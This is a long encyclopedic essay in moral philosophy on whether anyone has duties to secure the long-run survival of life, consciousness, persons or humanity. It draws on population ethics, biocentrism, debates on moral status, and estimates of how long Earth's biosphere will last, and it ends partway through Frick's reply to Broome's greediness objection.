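# Moral duties toward the long-run survival of consciousness and life

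## What long-run survival means and who could owe it

Moral duties toward the long-run survival of consciousness and life are duties to ensure that living or conscious beings continue to exist long after everyone now alive has died. Philosophers dispute whether anyone has such duties. Those who think so disagree about what has to survive (humanity, conscious beings of some kind, or life as such) and how much the living must give up for it. The subject belongs mainly to population ethics, which deals with choices about who will exist and how many. It also draws on theories of justice between generations, environmental ethics and, to a lesser extent, astrophysics.

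In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the English philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile and so happy that they do not mind having no children. Suppose everyone now alive takes it. They live contented lives and are the last generation. Have they done anything wrong?

This story removes almost everything that makes extinction frightening. Nobody dies early or in pain, worries about the end of the species, or grieves for the children they will not have. But a research programme that needs three more centuries will end unfinished, and one could say that it has failed even if the researchers feel fine about it. So the case works best if the last generation also drops every project that would continue after its members die. The question is then whether the absence of future people, by itself, gives anyone a reason not to take the drug.

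In Glover's account, killing is wrong partly because it fails to respect a person's autonomy and partly because being alive is valuable to that person. Neither reason applies to the people in the story, who chose the drug and still have lives worth living. If they do wrong, it must be for another reason, perhaps because the people who would have lived never will, or because humanity itself is valuable and would be lost.

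### Agents, patients and kinds of value

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and so can have duties. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby or a hen is only a patient. Since only agents can have duties, a duty to keep life going would at present fall on human beings, even if many other species stood to gain from it. It would also fall on any artificial agent that could act for moral reasons.

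Life, consciousness and sentience are different things to preserve. Bacteria, oaks and people are all alive. Consciousness means having experiences of any kind. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient. A person can also be alive without being conscious. In a well-known English case, the House of Lords allowed doctors to remove life support from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state after a brain injury and had no prospect of regaining consciousness. One of the judgments echoed a line from Glover's book, that life has value "only as a vehicle of consciousness".

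According to that line, life has no final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. Glover goes further and holds that consciousness, too, is valuable only because no one can experience a life as worthwhile without it. On this view, an Earth with only microbes would be valuable only as a place where conscious beings might evolve again. Someone who thinks life itself has final value would consider such a planet well worth keeping.

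A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. A duty, as used here, is what an agent must do once all the reasons are weighed, so failing to do it without an excuse is wrong. Two people can therefore agree that the end of humanity would be a loss and still disagree about whether to take the drug. One of them may think that the loss is a reason against taking it, but that the happiness of eight billion people is a stronger reason in favor.

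### Three strengths of duty

The least demanding duty is not to cause extinction. A stronger duty is to prevent extinction from any cause, which would require people to watch for asteroids and to cure a plague of sterility that they had no part in spreading. The most demanding duty is to extend survival as far as possible, which would still apply to an agent that had dealt with every present danger.

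In most settings a person can meet the duty not to cause extinction by doing nothing. Glover's case shows that this is not quite true of a whole generation, because the next generation exists only if enough people have children. If everyone chose not to have children, even without the drug in his case, humanity would still end, and it is not obvious whether they would have caused the extinction or merely failed to prevent it. Glover doubts that there is a large moral difference between killing someone and deliberately letting them die. If his doubt also applies to species, the moral difference between causing extinction and allowing it is much smaller. His doubt does not support the duty to extend survival, since a person can think it equally bad to push a man under a train and to leave him on the track without thinking that anyone must make him live to 120.

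The duty, if it exists, seems to fall on people jointly, with each person obliged to do a share or at least not to wreck the common effort. No single person ends humanity by taking the drug, and if nine people in ten took it, the remaining tenth could carry on. So the case doesn't directly support the idea that each individual must have children. A small group that could release an engineered pathogen is in a different position, because its members could end humanity by themselves.

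"As far as possible" is ambiguous, and a formula from the astronomer Milan Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* helps to show why. He divides every observer's existence into short stretches, which he calls observer-moments, and writes the total for a civilisation as Θ = ∫ N(t)·σ(t) dt, where N is the number of observers at time t, σ is the average density of their observer-moments, and the integral runs from the civilisation's beginning to its end. Ćirković proposes, as a working hypothesis and not as a moral rule, that intelligent communities tend to make Θ as large as they can, other things equal. A duty to extend survival could mean making Θ as large as possible, or it could mean delaying the civilisation's end for as long as possible. These aims can conflict, because a civilisation that keeps a few observers going on very little energy might last far longer than a crowded one but contain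 much less experience.

### How long survival could last

Based on the fossil record, mammal species typically last roughly a million years, though some last much longer and others much less. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, most of its time is still ahead.

The Earth offers far more time. The Sun brightens steadily as it ages, but the weathering of rock offsets some of the warming. In a warmer climate, rain dissolves silicate rock faster, and the dissolved material ends up as carbonate on the sea floor, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the surface. If this effect is strong, it keeps the temperature level but eventually removes so much carbon dioxide that photosynthesis fails. If it is weak, the carbon dioxide stays in the air and plants overheat.

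Estimates of when this will happen have become much later. A 1982 model by Lovelock and Whitfield predicted that photosynthetic life would last only another 100 million years, and for three decades after 1992 most studies put the figure at roughly a billion. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham and colleagues, 2024) used newer data on rock weathering and raised the estimate for land plants to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, with heat the likely cause of their extinction. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reached similar dates with a three-dimensional climate model. With a strong thermostat, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the conventional limit for the hardiest common type of photosynthesis, in 1.35 billion years. If some plants can survive on 1 part per million, they have 1.84 billion years.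 With a weak thermostat, most land plants overheat after 1.68 billion years and all of them after 1.87 billion.

These dates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) tested the 2024 model against two complications. Strong weathering of rock on the sea floor shortened the projected lifespan by about 300 million years. Random swings in volcanic carbon dioxide mattered more. With small swings, fewer than 1% of simulated biospheres died within 800 million years. With swings ten times as large, 84% did, although at that setting the model often cuts volcanic carbon dioxide to almost nothing, which may be unrealistic. An intermediate setting, which better matched reconstructions of the past, also produced a sizeable share of early deaths. Land plants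 will therefore probably survive for more than a billion years, but they could die out sooner.

Unprotected humans could not survive until the global average temperature reached even the lower of the two heat limits, 50 °C, compared with about 15 °C today. Microbes could outlast the plants. The oceans will be lost between 1.1 and 2.2 billion years from now, depending on the model, and in about 5 billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably engulf the Earth.

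Other stars will outlast the Sun, but not forever. Star formation will cease as galaxies use up their gas, and the era in which stars form and shine is usually said to end in about a hundred trillion years, a figure accurate to an order of magnitude at best. After that, according to Ćirković, the burnt-out remnants decay, even black holes evaporate, and the accelerating expansion of the universe cuts each cluster of galaxies off from the rest.

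Each of these limits calls for a different kind of action. To outlast a typical mammal species, humanity mainly has to avoid disasters, including those it causes, and it could succeed by luck, as some animal lineages have. Luck will not keep complex life going on an overheating Earth. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention that evolution might adapt some organisms to the brighter Sun and that technology might extend the habitable period further, but once the oceans are lost, somebody has to shield the planet, move it or leave it. Past the red giant phase, leaving looks like the only reliable option. After the stars go out, travel no longer helps, and survival depends on how much usable energy earlier generations left. Surviving any limit after the first requires beings that can foresee the problem and plan for it, so if humans died out and no comparable species replaced them, the rest of Earth's life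 would very probably die out as the Sun brightened.

### How the question arose

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, concluded in 1874 that allowing humanity to die out would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. Few people took up the question until nuclear weapons made it a practical concern. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, finds an early dispute on this point in the American magazine *The New Leader* of 26 May 1958. Bertrand Russell argued there that refusing a nuclear war would be better than fighting one, even if refusal meant a worldwide victory for totalitarian communism. He reasoned that despotisms pass, as earlier dark ages had, but extinction is permanent, and that risking it sacrifices all future generations to the anxieties of one.

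The American philosopher Sidney Hook answered in the same issue. He had trouble with the idea of an obligation to the unborn, which sounded to him as though millions of souls were waiting in eternity for their turn. "I do not share this theology," he wrote, adding that such souls, if they existed, might find bodies elsewhere. The two men continued the exchange in July. *Record Detail for 84936* (2004), from BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, gives the titles as "Freedom to Survive" for Russell's piece and "Bertrand Russell Retreats" for Hook's.

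Moynihan reverses the charge, saying that the real theology is trusting value to reappear on other planets. This seems a little unfair to Hook, who was mocking that idea, not relying on it. His serious point was that a duty must be owed to someone, and people who never exist cannot have a claim. Russell can reply that he was comparing outcomes, which does not require souls. But permanence makes a loss worse only if there is a loss, and Russell, at least as Moynihan reports his argument, assumes that there is one. Part of the quarrel was political. Hook (1962) later called it "patently absurd" to suppose that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror might hold until both sides agreed to controlled disarmament. Even if he was right, that would not settle the philosophical question.

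The question was still open when Jeff McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981) listed the moral reasons, "if any", for securing the indefinite survival of the human race among the field's unsolved problems. Philosophers have since proposed rival answers without settling on one. Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2020) contrasts the view that there is reason to maximize the number of happy lives with the view that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the fitting response. Hans Jonas had earlier made the continuation of human life an imperative in its own right, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, now makes the question a practical one. Melinda Roberts's *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) instead defends the position that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse. Roberts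 holds that what matters is doing the best one can for each person who does or ever will exist, and in Glover's story every such person does well.

An agent that wants to know what it owes has to answer these questions in a certain order. It needs to know what must survive before it can ask why, because a reason to preserve humans may not be a reason to preserve bacteria. Those reasons affect the answer to Hook's question of whether the agent owes survival to anyone in particular. Then it has to ask whether the future is worth securing, because an argument for survival that relies on future lives being happy becomes an argument against survival if those lives would be wretched. Only then can it sensibly work out how much present people should give up, and how much energy, matter and room an agent may use for itself before it leaves too little for others. The choice of means comes last, because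 a shelter, a seed bank and a fleet of starships save different things for different beings and require very different amounts of resources.

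## Deciding what has to survive

Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of what has to survive: life of any kind, conscious or sentient beings, persons (beings who can reason and act morally), and humanity as a community that continues through time. Earth currently has all four, so a policy that protects one usually protects the rest. Philosophers imagine cases in which one survives without the others to find out which matters.

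### Life of any kind

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), the chemist Michael Mautner argues for preserving a process that all known cells share, in which genes code for proteins that help to copy the genes. He points out that living things are more complex than anything else in nature, since even the simplest cell coordinates thousands of finely tuned molecules. Life also depends on laws of gravity, nuclear physics and chemistry that seem independent of one another but happen to suit it. All organisms belong to one family, and humans share about half their genome with yeast and over 90% with mice.

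Mautner then tries to derive a purpose from biology. He says that if two phenomena are identical in every observable respect, they are identical in fact. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and multiply, so he concludes that survival and multiplication are in effect the purpose of life, and that human beings share this purpose because they are alive. This argument doesn't work, because a river also behaves as if it were trying to reach the sea, and nobody has a duty to help it. Even if organisms did have such a purpose, a person could still ask whether to adopt it.

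Mautner's appeal to kinship is better. People feel closer to a cactus than to a rock, and he thinks they look for microbes in space partly to feel less alone. Someone can reasonably care about relatives without proving that they are better than other things, and Mautner admits that all ethics is subjective. But people usually care less about more distant relatives, and humans are only very distantly related to yeast.

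*The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, by the American philosopher Paul Taylor (1981), gave biocentrism a different foundation, which he later expanded into the book *Respect for Nature*. His theory combines an attitude of respect for living things, beliefs that make it appropriate, and rules for acting on it. The most important belief is that every organism pursues its own good in its own way. Drought is bad for an oak even though the oak feels nothing, whereas nothing is good or bad for a heap of sand. Taylor also denies that humans are inherently superior to other living things, and concludes that all organisms have equal inherent worth.

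Gene Spitler objected that if all living things have equal worth, killing insects and wildflowers is as bad as killing humans. Taylor rejected the charge in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983), but anyone who accepts equal worth still needs another principle to explain why people may eat vegetables.

A more important feature of Taylor's view for long-run survival is that it concerns individual organisms, not species or ecosystems. According to the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, his reason is that only individuals are alive. Respect for individuals is a reason not to cut down the last oak, but not obviously a reason to plant another after the last one has died, because an oak that never grows has no good that anyone could damage. Mautner can explain why somebody should plant it, since he values the pattern and not the particular tree, but he therefore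 treats individuals as replaceable. He measures the amount of life in kilogram-years, as ∫ B(t) dt, where B is the total mass of living things at time t, so a tonne of bacteria counts for as much as a tonne of people. He adds that humans may want to maximize conscious life in particular, but the formula doesn't account for this.

Taylor and Mautner would both condemn the last man in Richard Routley's *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (1973). He is the last person on Earth, and he spends his remaining time destroying every living thing he can reach, as painlessly as possible. In The Ethics Centre's *The last man on Earth*, a retelling for general readers, he kills even the microbes. Routley was arguing against the principle that people may do what they like as long as they do not harm other people or irreparably harm themselves. The last man seems to satisfy this principle,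 since no one else is left to harm, but most people who hear the story think he does wrong. Routley concluded that things other than human beings have value of their own.

Environmental philosophers have relied on this example so heavily that Roger Lamb, in *The Last Man*, set out to determine what it shows. It does not show that all life has final value, because some of the man's victims are dogs and elephants, and even a painless death deprives a dog of the rest of a pleasant life. To test the value of life as such, we have to suppose that he kills only plants and microbes, on a planet where no other sentient life remains or could evolve again. Many people will object much less to this. Those who still object may be judging the man rather than the loss, because there is something wrong with someone who spends his last days sterilizing ponds, even if the life in them does not matter. The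 example is also about destruction, so a person can condemn the last man and still doubt that he would have had a duty to spend those days watering plants that would otherwise die.

### Conscious and sentient beings

Taylor's oak can do well or badly, but this makes no difference to the oak, and many philosophers think it therefore doesn't matter morally. In Peter Singer's version of the argument, as Mogensen (2024) presents it in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, a being matters morally only if its life can go better or worse for it, and this requires sentience. Philosophers also make the point with zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* starts from the assumption that a zombie's life is never worth living. If that is correct, filling an empty galaxy with zombies would not benefit the zombies.

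In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) tried to show that something could be good even if nobody ever experienced it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being has ever seen or could see. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and he used the case against Sidgwick, who held that beauty has no value apart from conscious beings.

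Moore's verdict is hard to test because a reader has to picture the worlds to compare them, which brings back the spectator that the case is supposed to exclude. Moore also offers little to a reader who disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he believed that people recognize what is intrinsically good by direct insight, and that trying to prove such a judgement from other propositions was a sign of confusion. Even if his verdict is correct, it favours beauty rather than life, since a lifeless world could be beautiful and a living one could be the heap of filth. Later in the same book, Moore conceded that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing without consciousness could be intrinsically good.

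### Mogensen on consciousness and moral status

Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, questions the importance of consciousness from the opposite direction to Moore. He argues that consciousness may be neither sufficient nor necessary for being a moral patient.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen used an example from Andrew Lee of a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It has no thoughts, pleasures, pains or desires. Mogensen sees no reason to treat this creature any better than an otherwise identical organism that experiences nothing. If he is right, a future that contained only such creatures would preserve consciousness but would hardly be worth a sacrifice.

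A natural response is to require sentience instead, meaning the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, calls this position valence sentientism and distinguishes it from broad sentientism, which requires only experience of some kind. David Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious beings with serious intellectual and moral goals who never feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of them for a tiny benefit to a sentient creature. Mogensen agrees, though he doubts that consciousness alone explains why. The right requirement may therefore be weaker than sentience but stronger than consciousness.

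His argument that a being may not need consciousness to matter morally begins with the theory that people benefit when they get what they want. A man can want for years to finish a series of novels while seldom thinking about it, so desires need not be conscious at every moment. If a being without any experiences could also have desires, it could benefit or be harmed, and it would matter morally.

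Mogensen thinks this version is too simple. If desires are only dispositions to act in ways that one believes will produce some result, corporations plausibly have them, but, as he puts it, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." The simple version also fails to explain self-sacrifice. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what he is most motivated to do, yet he still gives something up. Mogensen therefore counts only desires that involve a positive emotion or some similar state, which excludes corporations because they have no emotions.

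The argument now depends on whether emotions can occur without experience. Mogensen cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but they did change how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. This is modest evidence, because the participants may have had feelings too slight or brief to report. They were also all conscious, so the experiments could show at most that a conscious creature sometimes has an unconscious emotion, not that something that has never experienced anything can have one.

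To test whether such emotions would matter, Mogensen uses a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Explorers find a planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families, and our best science shows that they experience nothing. A scientist is about to cut open a robot child when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue. Mogensen has the same intuition but gives it limited weight, because it is hard to picture a desperate mother who feels nothing. This seems to me a serious problem for the example, since people normally infer suffering from behaviour like pleading.

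Mogensen claims only that the possibility of unconscious moral patients deserves at least modest credence. He also considers autonomy, the capacity to direct one's life by rational reflection, as a separate reason to respect a being that nobody can benefit or harm. But autonomy may itself require consciousness. According to Qureshi and Wiblin's summary of the interview, he suspects that a rational agent needs justified beliefs and that conscious experience may be what justifies them.

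If Mogensen is right, a future in which nothing is conscious could still contain beings that matter morally. Flies might matter even if they experience nothing, because they show signs of something like fear. They stay agitated after a shadow passes overhead, and an anti-anxiety drug makes them more willing to cross open spaces. A machine might matter too, though Mogensen doubts that today's language models have emotions, since many theories tie emotion to monitoring a body. Other philosophers reject the idea. Walter Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* argues that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who defend a similar conclusion about AI agents, have not shown that welfare can exist without consciousness.

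If Mogensen is completely right, the question of survival still remains partly open. It may be wrong to cut up the robot child even if we have no reason to build more robots. Moral status concerns how to treat a being that exists, while a duty of survival also requires a reason to ensure that such beings go on existing.

### Persons

The philosopher Toby Ord gives such a reason for persons in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, so if they disappear, nothing will be left that can examine the world and try to make it more just. Derek Parfit described a related view that the greatest losses from extinction would be the future achievements of science, art and moral progress. Neither argument requires the survivors to have human bodies, and Ord counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity".

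In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests this view by imagining a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. People go on living and having children, but they can no longer make music, do science or use complex language. Those who care only about the achievements on Parfit's list have no reason to prefer this future to extinction, but someone who cares about sentience does if the infected people enjoy their lives.

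Everyone should accept that persons have practical importance, since the rest of Earth's life will need their help as the Sun brightens. But this shows only that persons are useful to the survival of other things, not that they are what has to survive. People who hold that persons are what has to survive also have trouble with the last man. He is the only person left, so his victims are not persons. Unless the victims' descendants might one day have become persons, people who hold this view need some other explanation of what he does wrong.

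### Humanity as a continuing community

Finneron-Burns argues that the simplest definition of humanity, all living human beings, does not capture what people want to preserve. Suppose a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can barely feed themselves and will never rebuild the population. The species still exists, but hardly anyone who worries about extinction would be reassured.

In Johann Frick's case of the vanishing generations, each generation disappears before the next is born, and the new people know nothing of those who came before. There are always plenty of humans, and they may be happy and clever, but nobody inherits a language, finishes an earlier generation's work or remembers the dead. Frick says that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The case is a problem for anyone who cares only about sentient beings or persons, since both survive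 in it. They can reply that the story is sad because each generation's life would be much better with a history, so the loss is to the people in it and not to some larger entity.

Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlasts every tree in it but needs new trees to survive. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She includes bodies because of Bernard Williams's point that it can matter to us that our own kind does science and writes operas, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos which species does. She accepts that, on this definition, humanity would be over if machines replaced humans, however much the machines achieved.

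The flourishing requirement is harder to accept. Finneron-Burns holds that humanity would end if everyone lived a wretched life, for instance under a worldwide tyranny. But the tyranny's victims would surely still be part of humanity, and their misery would be terrible partly for that reason. It seems better to say that humanity would survive in a state not worth preserving. Her definition also doesn't mention continuity, so it excludes Frick's vanishing generations only if a culture has to be inherited to count.

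Nobody can settle these disputes by definition. Richard and Val Routley made this point in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* about definitions of "moral" and "value" that exclude everything except humans. Such a definition contains a substantive claim that others may reject. The same is true of a definition of humanity that includes or excludes machines.

### Four futures compared

Suppose that a billion years from now Earth has only microbes. In a second future, it has many kinds of animals, some of them sentient, but no persons. In a third, machines do science and run an orderly society but experience nothing. In a fourth, the inhabitants are our greatly altered descendants. Mautner imagines people with bacterial genes that resist radiation, organs that photosynthesize, brains connected to computers and lifespans of thousands of years. Suppose they are also conscious, can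 act morally and remember their history.

| Future | Life | Conscious or sentient beings | Persons | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes only | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Animals without persons | Survives | Survive | Lost | Lost |
| Unconscious machines | Lost, for Mautner | Lost | Disputed | Lost, for Finneron-Burns |
| Altered descendants | Survives | Survive | Survive | Disputed |

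The machines are the hardest case. Mautner wants control to stay with biological brains because he holds that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life. But he also defines life more broadly, as a process that results in the self-reproduction of complex molecular patterns, and machines that built copies of themselves might meet that definition. Whether persons survive depends on whether something can act for moral reasons without experiencing anything. If it can, someone who values only moral agency should be content with this future. On Mogensen's argument, some of the machines might be moral patients even without being conscious, if they had emotions or were autonomous.

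Mautner still counts the altered descendants as life as long as they reproduce through genes and proteins, even if engineers add new amino acids or new letters to the genetic code. He would not call the change human extinction either, provided that our genes are preserved and extended in them. Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, thinks such a transformation might be very desirable. Finneron-Burns requires human bodies, which suggests that humanity would end at some point, but she does not say how different a body could become and still be human. If kinship is the reason for requiring human bodies, descendants who regard us as their ancestors have a much better claim than machines do.

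An agent that cannot decide between the four answers therefore has some reason to prefer the future with altered descendants, because it is the only one of the four futures that might satisfy everybody. Unaltered humans would also satisfy everybody, if they could last that long.

### Two common mistakes

The machines in the third future may not be conscious, even though they are intelligent, because intelligence concerns what a system can do, not whether it experiences anything. The creature on the sea floor would be conscious without being intelligent, and a corporation can pursue complicated goals without, as far as anyone can tell, having any experiences beyond those of its employees. Intelligent behaviour may still be evidence of consciousness, especially in animals whose brains resemble ours, but it is not proof. Finneron-Burns's example of minds uploaded to computers avoids the problem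 by stipulating that a successful upload preserves consciousness. Without that stipulation, a civilization could hand the future over to highly intelligent successors that experience nothing.

People change their minds, often without noticing, about what should survive. Mautner bases his ethics on the biological process that bacteria share with us, but when he asks whether life is worth expanding in a finite universe, he mentions the rich experiences of intelligent beings. A future with only microbes would contain no such experiences, so they cannot be a reason to secure it.

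Finneron-Burns finds a similar slip between "humans" and "humanity" in Frick, who argues that humanity has final value. Frick points out that a person can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns replies that if "it" refers to individual humans, we could cherish them but create no more, and humanity would die out, an implication Frick told her he does not intend. If "it" refers to humanity, there is only one instance, and the comparison with a forest applies. Anyone who wants the forest to last has a reason to replace trees that die, but that alone gives them no reason to plant as many as possible.

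## The argument from the good of future lives

A common argument for the survival of humanity holds that each additional life makes the world better, so we have a reason to create as many lives as possible. We should then also want humanity to last, because more people will live if it does. Frick calls this the Argument from Additional Lives.

### The premises

The argument has two premises:

1. If humanity survives for a long time, many more people will live than if it dies out soon, and their lives will on the whole be worth living.
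2. Other things equal, we have reason to make the total number of happy lives, past, present and future, as large as possible.

It follows that, other things equal, we have reason to ensure that humanity survives.

The first premise is a forecast, and the second is a moral claim that is usually supported by the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime well-being. A life with a well-being of zero is neither worth living nor worse than no life at all. Adding any life above zero raises the sum and so makes the outcome better. The words "other things equal" make the reason pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think that present people come first.

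The second premise gives no special importance to the length of the future. A comparison that goes back to Gregory Kavka's "The Futurity Problem" (1978) shows this. Suppose that one planet has ten billion people in each of a hundred generations, while a much larger planet has a trillion people in a single generation and none afterwards. Everyone on both planets has an equally happy life. Since each planet has a trillion happy lives, the argument gives us no reason to prefer the first. If the second planet had one more person, we would have reason to prefer the second.

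Most people who worry about extinction would find this strange. They think something goes wrong when the second planet empties, and a larger population beforehand does not seem to make up for it. A defender of the argument can reply that a good life is no better for being lived in a later century, and that nobody faces Kavka's choice in practice. The Earth can support only a limited number of people at once but could remain habitable for a very long time, so having many more lives requires many more generations. That is a fair reply, but it makes survival valuable only because it allows more people to live.

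### The repugnant conclusion

If only the sum of well-being matters, then enough small amounts of it can outweigh any large amount. It would follow that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Derek Parfit, who drew this consequence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called it the repugnant conclusion.

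The extra people can come later instead of all at once. Suppose that ten billion people live in each generation at a well-being level of 100, and that humanity lasts a thousand generations, for a total of 10¹⁵. If each generation instead lives at level 1, the total is higher once humanity lasts more than a hundred thousand generations. On the total view, a long enough drab future is therefore better than a shorter, splendid one.

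One can reach the conclusion without starting from the total view. If ten billion people live at level 100, it is hard to see how adding another ten billion at level 50, who take nothing from the others, makes things worse. Bringing everyone to level 76 then raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. The result, twenty billion people at 76, seems at least as good as the original ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population at a level just above zero.

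Caring about average well-being is a natural alternative, but many philosophers find its consequences at least as bad. One very happy person would be better than eight billion people who were slightly less happy. Adding a few people whose lives are torture could be better than adding many people with good but below-average lives, because the larger group could lower the average more. And if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether the next generation improves the world depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer have instead defended the repugnant conclusion. Part of the case for accepting it is that several proofs show that any theory that avoids it must give up some other principle that looks very plausible.

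### The intuition of neutrality

Many people would reject the argument earlier, at the second premise. They don't think a couple who decide against having a child have made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The intuition of neutrality is the corresponding claim about value, that adding a person with a worthwhile life does not in itself make the world better or worse.

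Most people object to creating someone whose life would be wretched. McMahan described an asymmetry in our reasons for creating people. If a person's life would be worse than no life at all, we have a strong reason not to create them, but if it would be worth living, that gives us little or no reason to create them. The asymmetry is harder to justify than either half alone, because if future misery counts against creating someone, one would expect future happiness to count in favour.

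Policymakers often assume, without noticing, that adding people to the population is neutral. *Should We Value Population* (Broome 2005) gives the example of safer roads, which save some people from an early death. Many of the survivors then have children who would otherwise never have existed. When a government weighs the cost of a crash barrier, it counts the years that the barrier adds to drivers' lives but not the lives of the drivers' future descendants, who may outnumber the drivers many times over in the coming centuries. This omission seems harmless if adding people is neutral.

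### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

Neutrality leads to a contradiction if it means that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without that person. Suppose a world has three people at wellbeing levels 3, 2 and 5, written (3, 2, 5). Adding a fourth person at level 2 gives (3, 2, 5, 2), and adding the same person at level 4 gives (3, 2, 5, 4). If each of these worlds were exactly as good as the original, they would be exactly as good as each other. But (3, 2, 5, 4) is better than (3, 2, 5, 2), because it is better for the fourth person and worse for nobody.

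So a defender of neutrality has to say the worlds are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Similarly, a student may think a career in medicine is neither better nor worse than one in music. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for doctors would make medicine better, but it usually doesn't. In the same way, (3, 2, 5) can be incommensurate with both four-person worlds, even though one of those two is better than the other.

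Neutrality therefore covers a range of welfare levels. Adding a fourth life at level 2, 3 or 4 makes the world neither better nor worse, and on the simplest version the same is true of adding any life worth living, however good. Neutrality in this sense also blocks the stepwise argument that the huge population in the repugnant conclusion is better, because the first step, adding people, is no longer an improvement, though it does not show that the huge population is worse.

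John Broome has spent much of his career trying to fit neutrality into a theory of value. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) examined whether any of three existing theories could accommodate it. His later objection to neutrality applies even to the incommensurate version.

### Broome's greediness objection

The objection is easiest to follow with Frick's numbers.

| Distribution | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Total |
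|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | does not exist | 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 13 |

Moving from A to C lowers the third person from 5 to 4, which is bad, and adds a fourth person at 4, which is supposed to be neutral. One would expect a bad change and a neutral change together to be bad overall, so C should be worse than A.

If neutrality means incommensurateness, however, C is not worse than A. Adding a fourth person to A at level 1 gives (3, 2, 5, 1), which by neutrality is not worse than A. C is better than (3, 2, 5, 1), since the same four people exist in both, and in C the third has one unit less while the fourth has three units more. If C were worse than A, then (3, 2, 5, 1) would be too, which neutrality rules out. So the new person's existence has somehow cancelled the third person's loss.

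Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it absorbs the badness of whatever happens alongside it. It can absorb goodness too. Suppose that safer roads raise the third person from 4 to 5 and lead to the birth of a fourth person at level 1, turning (3, 2, 4) into (3, 2, 5, 1). If the fourth person were instead born at level 3 and the third stayed at 4, the result would be (3, 2, 4, 3). This is better than (3, 2, 5, 1) but, according to neutrality, no better than (3, 2, 4). By the same reasoning as before, then, (3, 2, 5, 1) is not an improvement on (3, 2, 4).

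Almost every large policy changes who will be born and how many, so the problem arises in real policy as well as in small tables. Harvard University's lecture summary, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, reports Broome's worry that greedy neutrality threatens to undermine all our assessments of environmental and social policy. A heatwave that kills thousands is plainly bad, but if a warmer climate also changes the size of later generations, greedy neutrality may prevent us from concluding that the warming is bad overall. Giving up neutrality creates another difficulty, according to the summary, because we then have to account for every future change in population. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome nevertheless argues that policymakers should not ignore effects on population.

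Greediness has an odd result when present people make a sacrifice so that others can exist later. Neutrality implies that the additional lives do not make the outcome better, but also that we cannot say the sacrifice makes it worse, at least when the well-being in the new lives exceeds the loss. The same applies to Glover's contented last generation. On this view, their enjoyment of the drug does not make the childless outcome better than one in which they forgo it and humanity continues.

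### Frick's reply

Frick answers Broome by testing the principle behind the objection. The principle holds that if part of a change is neutral, the whole change is bad when the rest is bad and good when the rest is good. In the change from A to D, the second person rises from 2 to 4 and the third falls from 5 to 4. The three original people now have 11 units between them instead of 10, and have them more equally, so this part of the change is good. Adding the fourth person at 2 is neutral. The principle therefore implies that D is better than A.

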